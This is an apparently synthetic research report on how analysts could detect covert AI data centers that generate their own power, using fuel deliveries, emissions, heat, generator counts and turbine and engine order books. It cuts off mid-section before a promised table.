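# Detecting Off-Grid Power for Covert AI Compute: Fuel, Equipment and Emissions Traces

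## Why self-generated power matters for detecting AI compute

An AI data center is a building or campus filled with specialized chips that train and run AI models. The chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so a site needs a large power supply and enough cooling to match. Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that serves OpenAI, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Until recently, nearly every operator bought its electricity from a utility, which kept a record of the sale. Since 2024, a growing number have built their own power plants, most of them gas-fired. This makes it harder to find covert compute, because a utility has no sales records for an operator that buys no electricity. Covert compute is AI computing capacity that its operator hides from regulators, treaty partners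 or other outside observers.

Off-grid generation is electricity made for one site by generators with no connection to the public grid. Behind-the-meter generation is a wider category that includes any generation on the customer's side of the utility meter, whether or not the site also has a grid connection. Most industry figures count the wider category.

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, measured in watts, and energy is power multiplied by time, measured in watt-hours. A site that draws 10 megawatts (MW) for a full day uses 240 megawatt-hours. Running 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that is the usual unit of AI computing capacity, takes roughly 10 MW. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW.

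### Electricity as a signal

The owners of AI chips are easier to find through ordinary research than the buildings that house the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but that the large data centers in Epoch's catalog house only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for big, visible sites, so a harder search would find more. Still, finding the rest requires a property that all these buildings share, and electricity demand is an obvious candidate.

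A data center's electrical load is large and unusually steady, hardly changing at night when an office building's falls. Utilities have records of both size and steadiness because they meter customers for billing. But smelters, chip factories, paper mills, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10.3 GW. Utility records can therefore give an investigator a list of candidates, but size and steadiness alone will not show which ones run AI.

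Signs of AI training in a site's power draw might narrow the list of candidate sites. Chips that share a training run compute together, then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models whether a meter for a whole facility could pick out this rhythm. Detecting training is fairly easy close to the hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around a GPU's supply cables and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. It is harder at the scale of a facility, and self-generated power also limits where the meter can go. The utility's substation could house the meter for a grid-connected site, but a self-powered site's meter would have to go inside the operator's fence, because the whole circuit is there.

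### Power monitoring in verification proposals

Researchers who study how states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement have written about power monitoring since at least 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals and found that five included power monitoring.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring among the methods a state can use without the other side's permission. The monitoring state would obtain grid data by espionage, or place devices that measure activity on the grid. It would then estimate computation by multiplying the energy used by the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy. The result depends heavily on which chips the analyst assumes. Performance per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year, so the same energy could support roughly four times as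 many operations on chips three years newer. Wasil and colleagues expected such coarse measurements to catch only large violations. Their table of evasion techniques also briefly mentions placing a data center in a power plant. Self-generation is a similar technique in which the power plant is placed at the data center.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose surveillance of off-grid generation as well as of power grids. They estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW. Reactors on some aircraft carriers already produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so they think a state might well be able to generate that much covertly. They worry more that a state could divide the chips among distant sites, since techniques for training one model that way are improving. If it split 100,000 chips into twenty clusters of 5,000,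 each cluster would need about 6 MW, comparable to 5,500 American homes, which they judge too little to help find secret sites. They conclude that an international regime should track chips from the factory and treat the search for data centers as a complement, though a focus on data centers may be enough in less adversarial settings, such as domestic regulation.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rely on power even less. Their scheme uses power data mainly from sensors that inspectors install inside known data centers. For hidden ones, they list satellite images, open sources and information from suppliers, but not utility records, as supplements to stronger methods such as whistleblower programs. Their argument that evading a weak method can expose the evader to a better one also applies to self-generation. For example, an operator that builds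 underwater to escape satellites must hire one of the few firms that know how, and that firm's employees may talk.

A private power plant exposes its operator in much the same way. An operator that leaves the grid has to get generators from a manufacturer, a rental company or a second-hand dealer. If they run on gas or diesel, the fuel has to arrive by pipe, truck or rail, and burning it produces exhaust. The generators and the chips both give off heat. A trace is any such observable consequence of generating power. An analyst has to determine whether these traces can replace the utility's record, which was continuous, measured in megawatts and held by a single company. The traces are spread among many holders, and most have to be converted to megawatts.

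### Who controls the records

How hard a site is to detect depends a good deal on who is hiding it. A company that only wants to keep commercial secrets controls its press releases, the name of its project and the confidentiality clauses in its contracts. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data center in your town* warns that local documents may describe the site as a "technology campus" or "flex space". Plans for a substation, backup generators or unusually large power needs are more revealing than these labels. Such a company still applies for permits and files accounts, since breaking the law would normally cost it more than the secret is worth. The records therefore exist and are mostly accurate, though they are tedious to find.

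A company avoiding a regulator also controls what it files, and it may file nothing. However, it cannot alter the manufacturer's order book or the pipeline company's meter data, and a regulator with legal powers can demand both. The company cannot control satellite images either, so generators that appear in an image but not in any permit file are a lead. Self-generation probably hinders detection most in this case, because a domestic regulator could otherwise have asked the utility for its customer data.

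A state hiding a project from other states can direct its own utilities, pipeline companies, permit offices and customs service, and it can close its airspace. Koopmanschap and Barten sort detection methods by the access they need: power monitoring requires the utility's cooperation, aerial surveillance requires permission to fly, and satellites require neither. A foreign government loses less information when the project goes off-grid, because it never had the state's utility records unless it stole them. It still has its satellites and human sources. If the turbines are imported, the exporter's sales records are also beyond the hiding state's control.

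### The spread of private generation

Power plants with no grid connection beside large windowless buildings are now common in US planning documents. This makes self-generation a weaker warning sign than it was a few years ago, when such a plant would have stood out.

The research firm Cleanview has kept the most regular count of data centers that plan to generate their own power. In February 2026, its report *Bypassing the Grid* found 46 American data centers planning 56 GW of behind-the-meter generation. By June the count was 59 data centers and about 90 GW, according to the report's second edition, by Cleanview's chief executive, Thomas. By October developers had announced more than 100 gas plants totaling over 115 GW, with 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction, according to Cleanview figures reported by MIT Technology Review and summarized in Newsroom America's *Data center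 developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Operating capacity had nearly doubled since June, according to Thomas's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026). A March 2026 BloombergNEF analysis, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026), placed almost 90% of the world's planned projects in the United States.

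Martos (2026), writing for Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that catalogs power plants, reported a larger total in August 2026. It found 189 GW of American gas capacity in development to power data centers directly, with 16.9 GW of that under construction. The two totals differ in scope because Global Energy Monitor includes dedicated plants as well as behind-the-meter ones and leaves out anything under 50 MW.

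Much of this planned capacity will never run. Historically, about 30% of proposed US gas projects have reached operation, according to Thomas in an Axios story excerpted by Human Progress. DiChristopher and Staines (2026) of S&P Global expect generation beside data centers to serve 22 to 32 GW by 2030. More than half of the projects in Martos's data-center count have no named turbine or engine maker yet. Announcements can also overstate progress. The developer Fermi America describes its Project Matador as under construction, but satellite images reviewed in Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* showed no noticeable activity there for months.

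Even fewer sites operate entirely without the grid. Occam Edge, a firm that analyzes infrastructure risk, tracks 12 projects where on-site generation is the main power supply, with about 10.6 GW announced, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). For example, a Vantage Data Centers site in Sterling, Virginia, has drawn all its power from eight gas turbines since September 2025 because the utility could not connect it for years.

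Developers generate their own power to save time, so they have little reason to hide it. A grid connection in northern Virginia can take seven years, Thomas reports, and an AI data center can earn $10–12 million a year for each megawatt, so a developer will accept an inefficient power plant if it starts sooner. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set the example in 2024 when it trucked gas generators into Memphis and had its first chips running within about four months. The largest buyers now include Microsoft, which signed for more than 5 GW in 2026, and Google, which is deploying 930 MW of off-grid turbines at one campus, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Projects this big need tenants, lenders and permits, all of which create written records.

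Cleanview tracks power projects by combining air permits, securities filings and county site plans with satellite images. Its tracker includes a gas-engine plant at Novva's West Jordan site in Utah, which became one of the country's largest operating behind-the-meter projects with almost no press coverage. This is good evidence that outsiders can find an obscure plant, but much weaker evidence that they can find a hidden one, because the method relies on documents that the developers filed themselves.

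Running without the grid has also proved difficult. Axios reported that the turbines at a small off-grid site in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July 2026, and the operator switched to diesel generators while wildfire smoke was already polluting the air. Neighbors complained of burning lungs and noise, and a local official called for new laws. Stargate Abilene reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. New Mexico's top land official refused a gas pipeline meant to supply a 2.5 GW campus for Oracle and OpenAI. These problems help detection slightly, because breakdowns lead to complaints. But they also lead operators to install spare generators, so a generator count gives an upper limit on the computing load more than an estimate of it.

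### The kinds of plant

Most private plants at data centers burn natural gas in turbines or engines. A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and drives the hot gas through blades that turn a generator. A simple-cycle turbine releases its hot exhaust. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to raise steam and make more electricity, which saves fuel, but the large turbines it needs have long waiting lists. Aeroderivative turbines are adapted from aircraft engines, and some models are compact enough to travel on trailers. An aeroderivative turbine can also be simple-cycle. Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene, has ordered 29 aeroderivative units from GE Vernova, totaling nearly 1 GW.

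Reciprocating engines are piston engines that drive generators, and operators install them in large numbers. Meta's El Paso site is due to have 813 engines of 450 kW each, 366 MW in all, and to run them off-grid for its first five years. More data centers are planning to use engines because turbines are scarce. Martos found that planned engine capacity for data centers more than tripled in six months, to 45 GW.

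Fuel cells generate electricity through a chemical reaction between fuel and oxygen, with no flame. Those on order for data centers mostly run on natural gas and still emit carbon dioxide.

Hausfather (2026), in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*, used Cleanview's data to estimate that the overall equipment mix is 46% simple-cycle turbines, 34% engines and 14% fuel cells, with almost no combined-cycle plant. These shares are rough because the equipment is identified for only about 30% of planned capacity.

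Flames produce nitrogen oxides (NOx) because, at high temperatures, the nitrogen and oxygen in air combine into nitric oxide (NO) and nitrogen dioxide (NO2). Fuel cells have no flame, so they produce almost no NOx. Most of the NOx from a turbine or engine leaves as NO, and part of that turns into NO2 as the plume mixes with the surrounding air. Air permits generally limit total NOx, while satellites measure only NO2, so an analyst has to convert one into the other before comparing them.

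## What a given computing load must burn, emit and give off as heat

An analyst can calculate a site's electricity use from its chips, its fuel use from its electricity use, and its exhaust gases and heat from its fuel use. An analyst who finds a gas delivery or an exhaust plume can work backward to megawatts, and then to chips. One example is a site that uses 100 MW around the clock and generates all of it with simple-cycle gas turbines.

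### From chips to site power

Servers use most of a data center's electricity, but cooling, lighting and power conversion also use some. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. COMPASS Research Consortium's *On-Site Power Generation Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers*, a white paper from the University of Texas at Austin, puts typical values at 1.2 to 1.5.

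At a PUE of 1.3, a 100 MW site has about 77 MW for computing. An H100 and its share of the server draw roughly 1 kW, so the site can run about 77,000 H100s. It could run about 83,000 at a PUE of 1.2, or 67,000 at 1.5.

Newer chips draw more power each. Colossus 2, the Memphis data center of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had roughly 770,000 GPUs and a computing demand of nearly 1 GW in July 2026, according to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026). That is about 1.3 kW per chip. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so 77,000 H100-equivalents is a low estimate for a 100 MW site with recent hardware.

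A few percent of the electricity never reaches the data center, because the power plant uses some and the wires lose some. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) allow 3% for this in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*. The figures below don't include these losses, so they are about 3% too low.

### From electricity to fuel

Heat rate is the fuel energy that a plant burns per unit of electricity, usually in British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour. A lower heat rate means a more efficient plant. Gas companies measure energy in millions of Btu (MMBtu), and one cubic foot of natural gas contains about 1,026 Btu.

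The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects test results from American power plants. EIA's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source* gives 10,999 Btu per kWh for gas turbines in 2024, or 11.0 MMBtu per MWh. For the 100 MW site:

- 100 MW × 24 hours = 2,400 MWh of electricity per day
- 2,400 MWh × 11.0 MMBtu per MWh = 26,400 MMBtu of fuel per day
- 26,400 MMBtu ÷ 0.001026 MMBtu per cubic foot = 25.7 million cubic feet of gas per day

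Other plants need different amounts of fuel to supply the same 100 MW. The next table uses EIA's 2024 heat rates and standard fuel factors from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

| Plant supplying 100 MW | Heat rate (Btu/kWh) | Fuel per day | CO2 (metric tons per hour) | Heat released at the power plant (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle gas turbines | 10,999 | 25.7 million cubic feet | 58 | 222 |
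| Combined-cycle gas plant | 7,548 | 17.7 million cubic feet | 40 | 121 |
| Gas reciprocating engines | 8,924 | 20.9 million cubic feet | 47 | 162 |
| Diesel generators | 10,512 | 183,000 gallons | 78 | 208 |

These heat rates are averages for machines at full load, and individual models vary a lot. EPA's *Stationary Gas Turbines* (2000) gives efficiencies of 15–42% for simple-cycle turbines and 38–60% for combined-cycle plants, while EIA's averages work out to 31% and 45%. A simple-cycle turbine at the top of EPA's range would burn about a quarter less gas than the table shows.

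Running below full load wastes fuel, though the effect on the national average is small. Qiang and colleagues note that American gas turbines averaged 11.18 MMBtu per MWh in operation in 2024, less than 2% above the tested figure. The effect can be larger at a single site, because efficiency drops substantially when load falls below half. Engines lose less efficiency than turbines at 50–80% of their rating, according to Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*.

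The fuel calculation also goes out of date slowly. The average gas turbine's heat rate fell by only 3% between 2014 and 2024, while chips improve by far more than that every year. An old estimate of a site's power in megawatts may therefore still be usable long after the estimate of its computing capacity is not.

Mixing two definitions of fuel energy puts an error of about a tenth into the fuel estimate for a gas turbine. EPA's factors use the higher heating value, which includes the heat that water vapor in the exhaust would release if it condensed. Manufacturers often leave that heat out, which makes a turbine look about a tenth more efficient on its data sheet.

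### Carbon dioxide and heat

The 100 MW site burns 1,100 MMBtu of natural gas an hour and emits about 58 metric tons of CO2 an hour, based on the current factor of 53.06 kg per MMBtu in EPA's *GHG Emission Factors Hub* (2025). A calculation from the carbon in the gas gives nearly the same factor. EPA (1995) treats natural gas as 75% carbon by weight, with 0.0239 MMBtu of energy per pound. Each pound of carbon makes 3.67 pounds of CO2, because a CO2 molecule weighs 44 units and its carbon atom weighs 12. Burning 1 MMBtu of gas therefore makes 3.67 × 0.75 ÷ 0.0239 = 115 pounds of CO2, or 52.2 kg, which is less than 2% below the current factor.

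Changing the burner hardly alters this result, because EPA found that nearly all the carbon becomes CO2 however the turbine is set up. The carbon monoxide that forms instead is too little to matter. Diesel contains more carbon per unit of energy than natural gas, so its factor is 73.96 kg, and diesel generators emit a third more CO2 than simple-cycle turbines even though they burn slightly less fuel energy.

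Almost all the fuel's energy ends up as heat. One kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 Btu, so a turbine that burns 10,999 Btu to make it takes in 3.2 units of energy for each unit of electricity. The 100 MW site therefore burns fuel at a rate of 322 MW. Of this, 222 MW leaves at the power plant, mostly in the exhaust. The other 100 MW goes to the data center as electricity, becomes heat in the chips and cooling equipment, and leaves through the cooling system. About a tenth of the fuel's energy leaves the stack in uncondensed water vapor, so the heat that warms the air at the plant is closer to 190 MW.

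How the heat leaves depends on the machine. A simple-cycle turbine releases it up the stack in very hot gas, an engine sheds a good part of it through radiators, and a combined-cycle plant loses much of it where its steam condenses. But an operator can reduce the total heat only by burning less fuel. The same is true of CO2, except at a plant with carbon capture, which Google and Crusoe are exploring for gas generation.

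Estimating the load from measured CO2 requires knowing the type of plant. A source emitting 58 tons an hour could be a 100 MW simple-cycle plant, a 146 MW combined-cycle plant, 123 MW of gas engines or 75 MW of diesel generators. The largest of these is nearly twice the smallest, and a picture of the equipment would remove most of that uncertainty.

### Nitrogen oxides, methane and noise

NOx is much harder to predict because it depends on how hot the flame gets. EPA says NOx formation rises exponentially with temperature, so small changes in combustor design have large effects. Newer turbines mix the fuel with extra air before burning it, which keeps the flame cooler. Others inject water or steam, which can cut NOx by 60% or more. Humidity and air temperature alone can change emissions by 30%.

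Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes NOx after combustion. The operator injects ammonia into the exhaust, where it reacts with the NOx on a catalyst to form nitrogen and water.

The best-documented case is the turbine fleet in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers Colossus 2. Qiang and colleagues estimated its emissions from each unit's capacity, operating hours, heat rate and emission factor. Their estimates were about 0.46 kg of NOx per MWh for units without SCR and about 0.04 kg for those with it. At those rates, a 100 MW plant would emit about 46 kg an hour without SCR and 4 kg with it. Seven SCR-equipped turbines in Abilene, Texas, emitted even less in stack tests, about 0.02 kg per MWh.

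Permits usually state NOx limits as a concentration in the exhaust, in parts per million (ppm), which an analyst can convert to mass per MWh. CustomsMobile's *Nitrogen Oxide Emission Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines*, a reprint of US federal limits, equates 25 ppm with 0.092 pounds per MMBtu. At 11.0 MMBtu per MWh, that is 1.01 pounds (0.46 kg) per MWh, the same as the Southaven estimate without SCR. The federal limit for eligible new gas turbines in the temporary category is also 25 ppm. The 2 ppm limit in the permit for Southaven's permanent plant converts to just under 0.04 kg per MWh.

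NOx is a poor measure of a plant's size unless the analyst knows whether the plant has selective catalytic reduction (SCR). The 41 permanent turbines planned at Southaven total roughly 1,240 MW, and Gauld and colleagues calculate that the turbines' permit allows about 47 kg of NOx an hour in total. A 100 MW plant without SCR would emit as much. Gauld and colleagues could not have detected either plant with their satellite method.

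The figure of 0.46 kg is disputed. Gauld and colleagues used satellite measurements of the same fleet and got 0.93 kg per MWh for the units without SCR. They divided emissions by installed capacity, as if every unit always ran at full output. The units ran well below that, so the satellite result implies a higher rate per megawatt-hour actually generated, more than twice the 0.46 kg figure. Ground-based evidence better supports the lower figure. Stack tests of two turbines in California, of a model also used at Southaven, found 0.36 and 0.38 kg per MWh, compared with 0.36 kg in the inventory, and Southaven's gas deliveries are consistent with the inventory's total. The 0.46 kg figure is the better default, but a fleet in poor condition could emit several times as much.

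Engines have no comparable single figure for NOx because their emissions depend on the model, how the operator tunes it and whether it has a catalyst. The air permit or the manufacturer's data is therefore a better guide than an average. A combined-cycle plant that burns no extra fuel to raise steam emits as much NOx per unit of fuel as the same turbine in simple cycle, but about a third less per MWh because it uses less fuel to generate each MWh.

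Methane in the exhaust is mostly fuel that did not burn. EPA's emission factor is 1 gram of methane per MMBtu of gas burned, or about 1.1 kg an hour for the 100 MW turbine plant. That plant burns about 21 metric tons of gas an hour, so if 1% escaped unburned, it would emit about 200 kg of methane an hour. EPA uses the same factor for all machines, although piston engines generally let more unburned gas through than turbines do. Leaks from pipes and valves would add to the exhaust emissions.

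Noise is no use for estimating the size of a site. Neighbors can hear that generators are running, but can hardly tell how many. COMPASS Research Consortium reports levels from around 35 to over 85 decibels at homes near data centers. That 50-decibel range is a 100,000-fold difference in sound intensity, and distance, mufflers and enclosures account for far more of it than power output does.

### Counting machines and land

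Pandey and colleagues give typical sizes for each kind of generator. High-speed engines produce 3–5 MW each and medium-speed engines 7–20 MW. Industrial gas turbines, designed for use on land, produce about 5–50 MW, and aeroderivative turbines usually 30–60 MW. Bloom Energy's fuel cells come in units of 325 kW. Some sites use even smaller engines. Generating 100 MW with the 450 kW model planned for Meta's El Paso site would take more than 220 engines, not counting spares.

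Spares add to these counts. In one of Pandey and colleagues' examples, a 200 MW load takes nine 30 MW aeroderivative turbines, with seven running at about 95% of their rating, one ready to replace a failed unit and one free for maintenance. In another, the same load takes 26 engines of 11 MW each, with 23 running at about 80% and three spare. Installed capacity in the two examples is 35% and 43% above the load. Meta's Socrates South plant in Ohio has 30 machines of four types, totaling 306 MW for a 200 MW load.

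The next table applies similar margins to all three site sizes. Its fuel, gas and heat figures assume simple-cycle turbines. A 10 MW site would more likely use engines, which burn about a fifth less gas.

| | 10 MW site | 100 MW site | 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s at a PUE of 1.3 | 7,700 | 77,000 | 770,000 |
| Fuel (MMBtu per day) | 2,640 | 26,400 | 264,000 |
| Natural gas (million cubic feet per day) | 2.6 | 25.7 | 257 |
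| CO2 (metric tons per hour) | 5.8 | 58 | 584 |
| NOx without SCR (kg per hour) | 4.6 | 46 | 460 |
| NOx with SCR (kg per hour) | 0.4 | 4 | 40 |
| Heat from the power plant (MW) | 22 | 222 | 2,220 |
| Heat from computers and cooling (MW) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4.5 MW engines, with spares | 5 | about 32 | about 310 |
| 30 MW turbines, with spares | too large | 6 | about 45 |
| Land for generators (hectares, very rough) | 0.1 | 1 | 7 |

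Spare engines make up a larger share of generating capacity at small sites. The 10 MW site has five 4.5 MW engines, which total 22.5 MW, more than twice what it uses, because two are spares and the other three run below their rating.

The land figures are only accurate to within a factor of a few. Six 30 MW turbines, each on a plot of 20 by 40 meters, would cover about half a hectare, and doubling that for transformers, gas equipment and roads gives one hectare, or 2.5 acres. The 10 MW figure allows 6 by 18 meters for each engine in a container, again doubled. Operators can also stack small generators vertically, so a plant in a small yard may still have a large capacity. The servers also need little room. At the 60–120 kW per rack that COMPASS gives for AI equipment, the 100 MW site's servers would fit in roughly 640 to 1,280 racks.

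Estimating computing load from generating equipment is less reliable than it appears from the table. VoltaGrid, a power supplier for data centers, is installing 2.3 GW of engines to support 1.4 GW of computing equipment at a Vantage campus in Shackelford County, Texas. Pandey and colleagues attribute most of the difference to cooling on the hottest days and only 10–17% to spare engines. The plant will therefore have unused capacity for much of the year, when cooling needs less power.

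The gap was wider at Southaven. Sixty of the turbines ran for a combined 21,439 hours in June 2026, or about half the time on average. Qiang and colleagues assume that they ran at 80% of their rating while on, which puts average output at about 40% of capacity. An analyst who counted the turbines in a photograph and assumed that all of them were running at full capacity would have overestimated the load by a factor of two and a half.

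## Tracking orders for new turbines and engines

An analyst can look for a private power plant's generators before they reach the site, because buyers order large machines months or years ahead. The maker knows who the buyer is, how much power the machine can produce and usually where it will go.

### The makers and their delivery times

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries dominate the market for heavy-duty gas turbines, the machines of up to several hundred megawatts that utilities buy for combined-cycle plants. They have roughly 80% of the market for the largest and most efficient models, according to Thomas. GE Vernova had 116 GW under contract in mid-2026, up from 100 GW a quarter earlier, and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). It expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year, according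 to a Russian trade report (ServerNews, *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, 2026). Jaffe (2026) puts the backlog at 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large models.

These totals are not directly comparable. GE Vernova's includes slot reservations, which hold a place in the production queue for a customer without a firm order. Siemens Energy reports firm orders separately. These were about 60 GW earlier in 2026, when the company expected orders and reservations together to reach 90–100 GW by the end of its fiscal year, according to S&P Global. Siemens Energy had no free slots before fiscal 2028, and those for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly.

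Smaller turbines come from more companies. GE Vernova leads in aeroderivative models, and Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines sells turbines of 16.5 to 38 MW. Siemens Energy, Baker Hughes and ProEnergy also compete. ProEnergy builds 50 MW turbines around overhauled Boeing 747 engines.

Caterpillar and INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, have the largest gas-engine orders from data centers. Wärtsilä, Everllence, Cummins and Bergen also make large engines. Engines arrive much sooner than heavy-duty turbines, so an analyst can get about five years' notice from a turbine order but may get less than one from an engine order. For example, a developer ordered 2 GW of Caterpillar engines in January 2026 for the Monarch campus in West Virginia, with deliveries due to start that September.

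In June 2026, Thomas calculated each manufacturer's share of the roughly 27 GW of equipment permitted or installed at American behind-the-meter data centers. Caterpillar had 33%, GE Vernova 32%, the fuel cell maker Bloom Energy 14%, INNIO 11% and ProEnergy 4%. By September, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, counted 75 GW of firm orders for such sites. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, tracks manufacturers' orders as well as permits, so the gap suggests that a lot of ordered equipment does not appear in permit files. But SemiAnalysis sells its project data, and outsiders cannot check the total.

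### Records that an order leaves

Publicly traded manufacturers publish their order totals every quarter but rarely name their customers. According to ServerNews, GE Vernova has about 100 buyers of gas equipment in 25 countries, and a fifth of them are data center operators. GE Vernova does not publish the list of buyers, though it is short enough for one person to check.

Press releases name some buyers. JPT's *Gas Turbine Order Furthers Baker Hughes’ Attention on Data Centers* describes a sale of ten turbines, enough for up to 250 MW, to the power developer Twenty20 Energy. The announcement gives the model, the first delivery year (2027) and the destination states (Georgia and Texas). An analyst could then look for Twenty20's projects in those states.

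A reservation agreement appears earlier than a firm order but is weaker evidence. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy aims to turn reservations into firm orders within six to twelve months on average. Even a firm order may not be tied to a site, because some buyers are speculators who hope to use the shortage to resell their place in the queue, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

Customs data covers only machines that cross a border, so an engine that Caterpillar builds and sells within the United States leaves no customs record. The international tariff code separates gas turbines above 5 MW from smaller ones, so trade statistics can reveal an unusual rise in a country's imports of either size. These statistics don't include buyers' names. Individual shipment records often do, although the name may be a freight company's. Some US sea cargo records are public, but in many countries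 only the customs service can read shipment records.

A heavy-duty turbine can weigh hundreds of tons, and a hauler needs a permit to move it by road. Road authorities keep records of these permits, which list the route and dates and can help an analyst find the approximate site even if the buyer's name is missing. Engines and small turbines are much lighter, so their permits are harder to distinguish from those for construction machinery.

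The maker usually keeps learning about a machine after delivery because it sells the parts and maintenance. GE Vernova has $93 billion in outstanding service orders across the whole company, nearly as much as its equipment orders. Service records also distinguish a main power plant from a set of backup generators. Holbrook and colleagues note that a Caterpillar engine needs its first large overhaul after 20,000 running hours. An engine that runs 8,000 hours a year reaches that point in two and a half years, while a backup generator might never do so.

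Many manufacturers also monitor their machines remotely to catch faults early. The data can include running hours and output, which makes it the closest substitute for a utility's meter readings. Normally only the manufacturer and the operator see it, and the manufacturer loses access if the operator stops sharing it.

Battery orders can help distinguish AI sites from other buyers of generators. AI training makes a site's load change faster than gas generators can follow. Holbrook and colleagues report that the load at xAI's first Memphis site jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second, and that xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries in response. Meta's plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, will have 339 MW of batteries beside 350 MW of gas generation, according to Thomas. A factory would rarely need so much storage for its generators, though a solar developer might buy as many batteries.

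### The Abilene and Shackelford County orders

Crusoe bought ten GE Vernova turbines in December 2024 and another 19 in June 2025. Anyone who knew the model, the LM2500XPRESS, could work out that the 29 turbines had a combined capacity of nearly 1 GW, but their destination was less certain. By January 2026, Crusoe had completed ten turbines at Stargate Abilene, with a combined capacity of 360 MW. Thomas lists another 840 MW of Crusoe's turbines as going to Abilene "or other sites". An analyst who assigned all 29 to Abilene in early 2026 would have overestimated the plant's operating capacity by a factor of almost three.

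Crusoe's next order is easy to confuse with this one because it was also for 29 turbines. Crusoe placed it in December 2025 with Boom Supersonic, a company developing a supersonic airliner, ordering 1.21 GW for $1.25 billion.

The engines ordered for Shackelford County have a clear destination, but their number is uncertain. In October 2025, Oracle announced a 2.3 GW deal with VoltaGrid that covers its Texas data centers, including the Vantage campus there. Thomas counts 620 Jenbacher engines at that campus, totaling 2.58 GW, while Holbrook and colleagues count "over five hundred" of 4.25 MW each. Supplying 2.3 GW would take 541 engines of that size, so the lower count fits Oracle's announcement. Thomas's figures imply an average of about 4.2 MW per engine, which would fit a mixture of Jenbacher's 4.5 MW and 3.3 MW models. The two capacity figures differ by only 12%, so either is good enough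 to judge whether the site could run a large AI project.

Neither buyer was hiding, so the two cases do not test whether outsiders would notice a secret order.

### Supply concentration and its limits

The main argument for tracking orders is that few companies can make the equipment. Mark Nelson, who runs a nuclear and energy consultancy, told Fortune that "only a few companies on Earth" can make the most efficient gas turbines. If every large private plant needed one, a government could find nearly all the candidates in those companies' order books. The equipment is also scarce, so a buyer who wants a gigawatt quickly has to compete for delivery slots, and more people in the industry are likely to hear about the order.

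However, private data centers mostly avoid heavy-duty turbines, which have the most concentrated supply. Only one project in Thomas's survey planned to use them on site. The other developers chose smaller machines, which far more companies can make. Holbrook and colleagues found 22 manufacturers with orders of several hundred megawatts for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. Boom had never sold a power generator before Crusoe's order, so a watch list of established turbine makers would have missed it.

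Thomas's finding that five makers have 94% of the market seems to contradict this, but it covers only equipment that Thomas could identify. Two very large Caterpillar projects account for 6 GW of that equipment. Smaller makers may well have a larger share of the projects whose equipment is undisclosed.

Engines are also harder to track because factories, hospitals, greenhouses and oil fields all buy them. Enchanted Rock, which supplies generators to Meta and Anthropic, uses a 0.5 MW unit built around a 21.9-liter V12 engine. An order for five 4.5 MW engines, enough for a 10 MW computing site including spares, could just as easily come from a factory.

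Even a complete order book may not name the company that will use the computers. In Shackelford County, INNIO makes the engines, VoltaGrid supplies the power, Vantage develops the campus, and OpenAI uses it through a contract with Oracle. INNIO's records could show a sale to VoltaGrid and no mention of AI. Microsoft has similarly contracted with the oil company Chevron for 2.7 GW of behind-the-meter power. An analyst also needs a lease, a permit or a power contract to connect the turbines or engines to an AI company.

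Order tracking has a larger gap in China, which can make much of the equipment itself. Dongfang Electric, Shanghai Electric and Harbin Electric all build gas turbines. They have relied heavily on foreign designs, but Dongfang's own 50 MW model entered commercial service in 2023. Three could supply a 100 MW site, with one as a spare. Weichai and other Chinese companies make large engines. These machines would not appear in foreign order books or customs records unless China exported them. China still trails in the largest and most efficient turbines, but a state that wanted a secret site could accept the higher fuel bill of less efficient ones.

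### How large an order stands out

GE Vernova shipped 3 GW of gas turbines in the second quarter of 2026, a pace of 12 GW a year, according to Jaffe. It plans to make 24 GW a year by 2028, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. The world total in the next table is a rough estimate that assumes GE Vernova makes between a quarter and half of the world's gas turbines by capacity. INNIO's figures come from Holbrook and colleagues.

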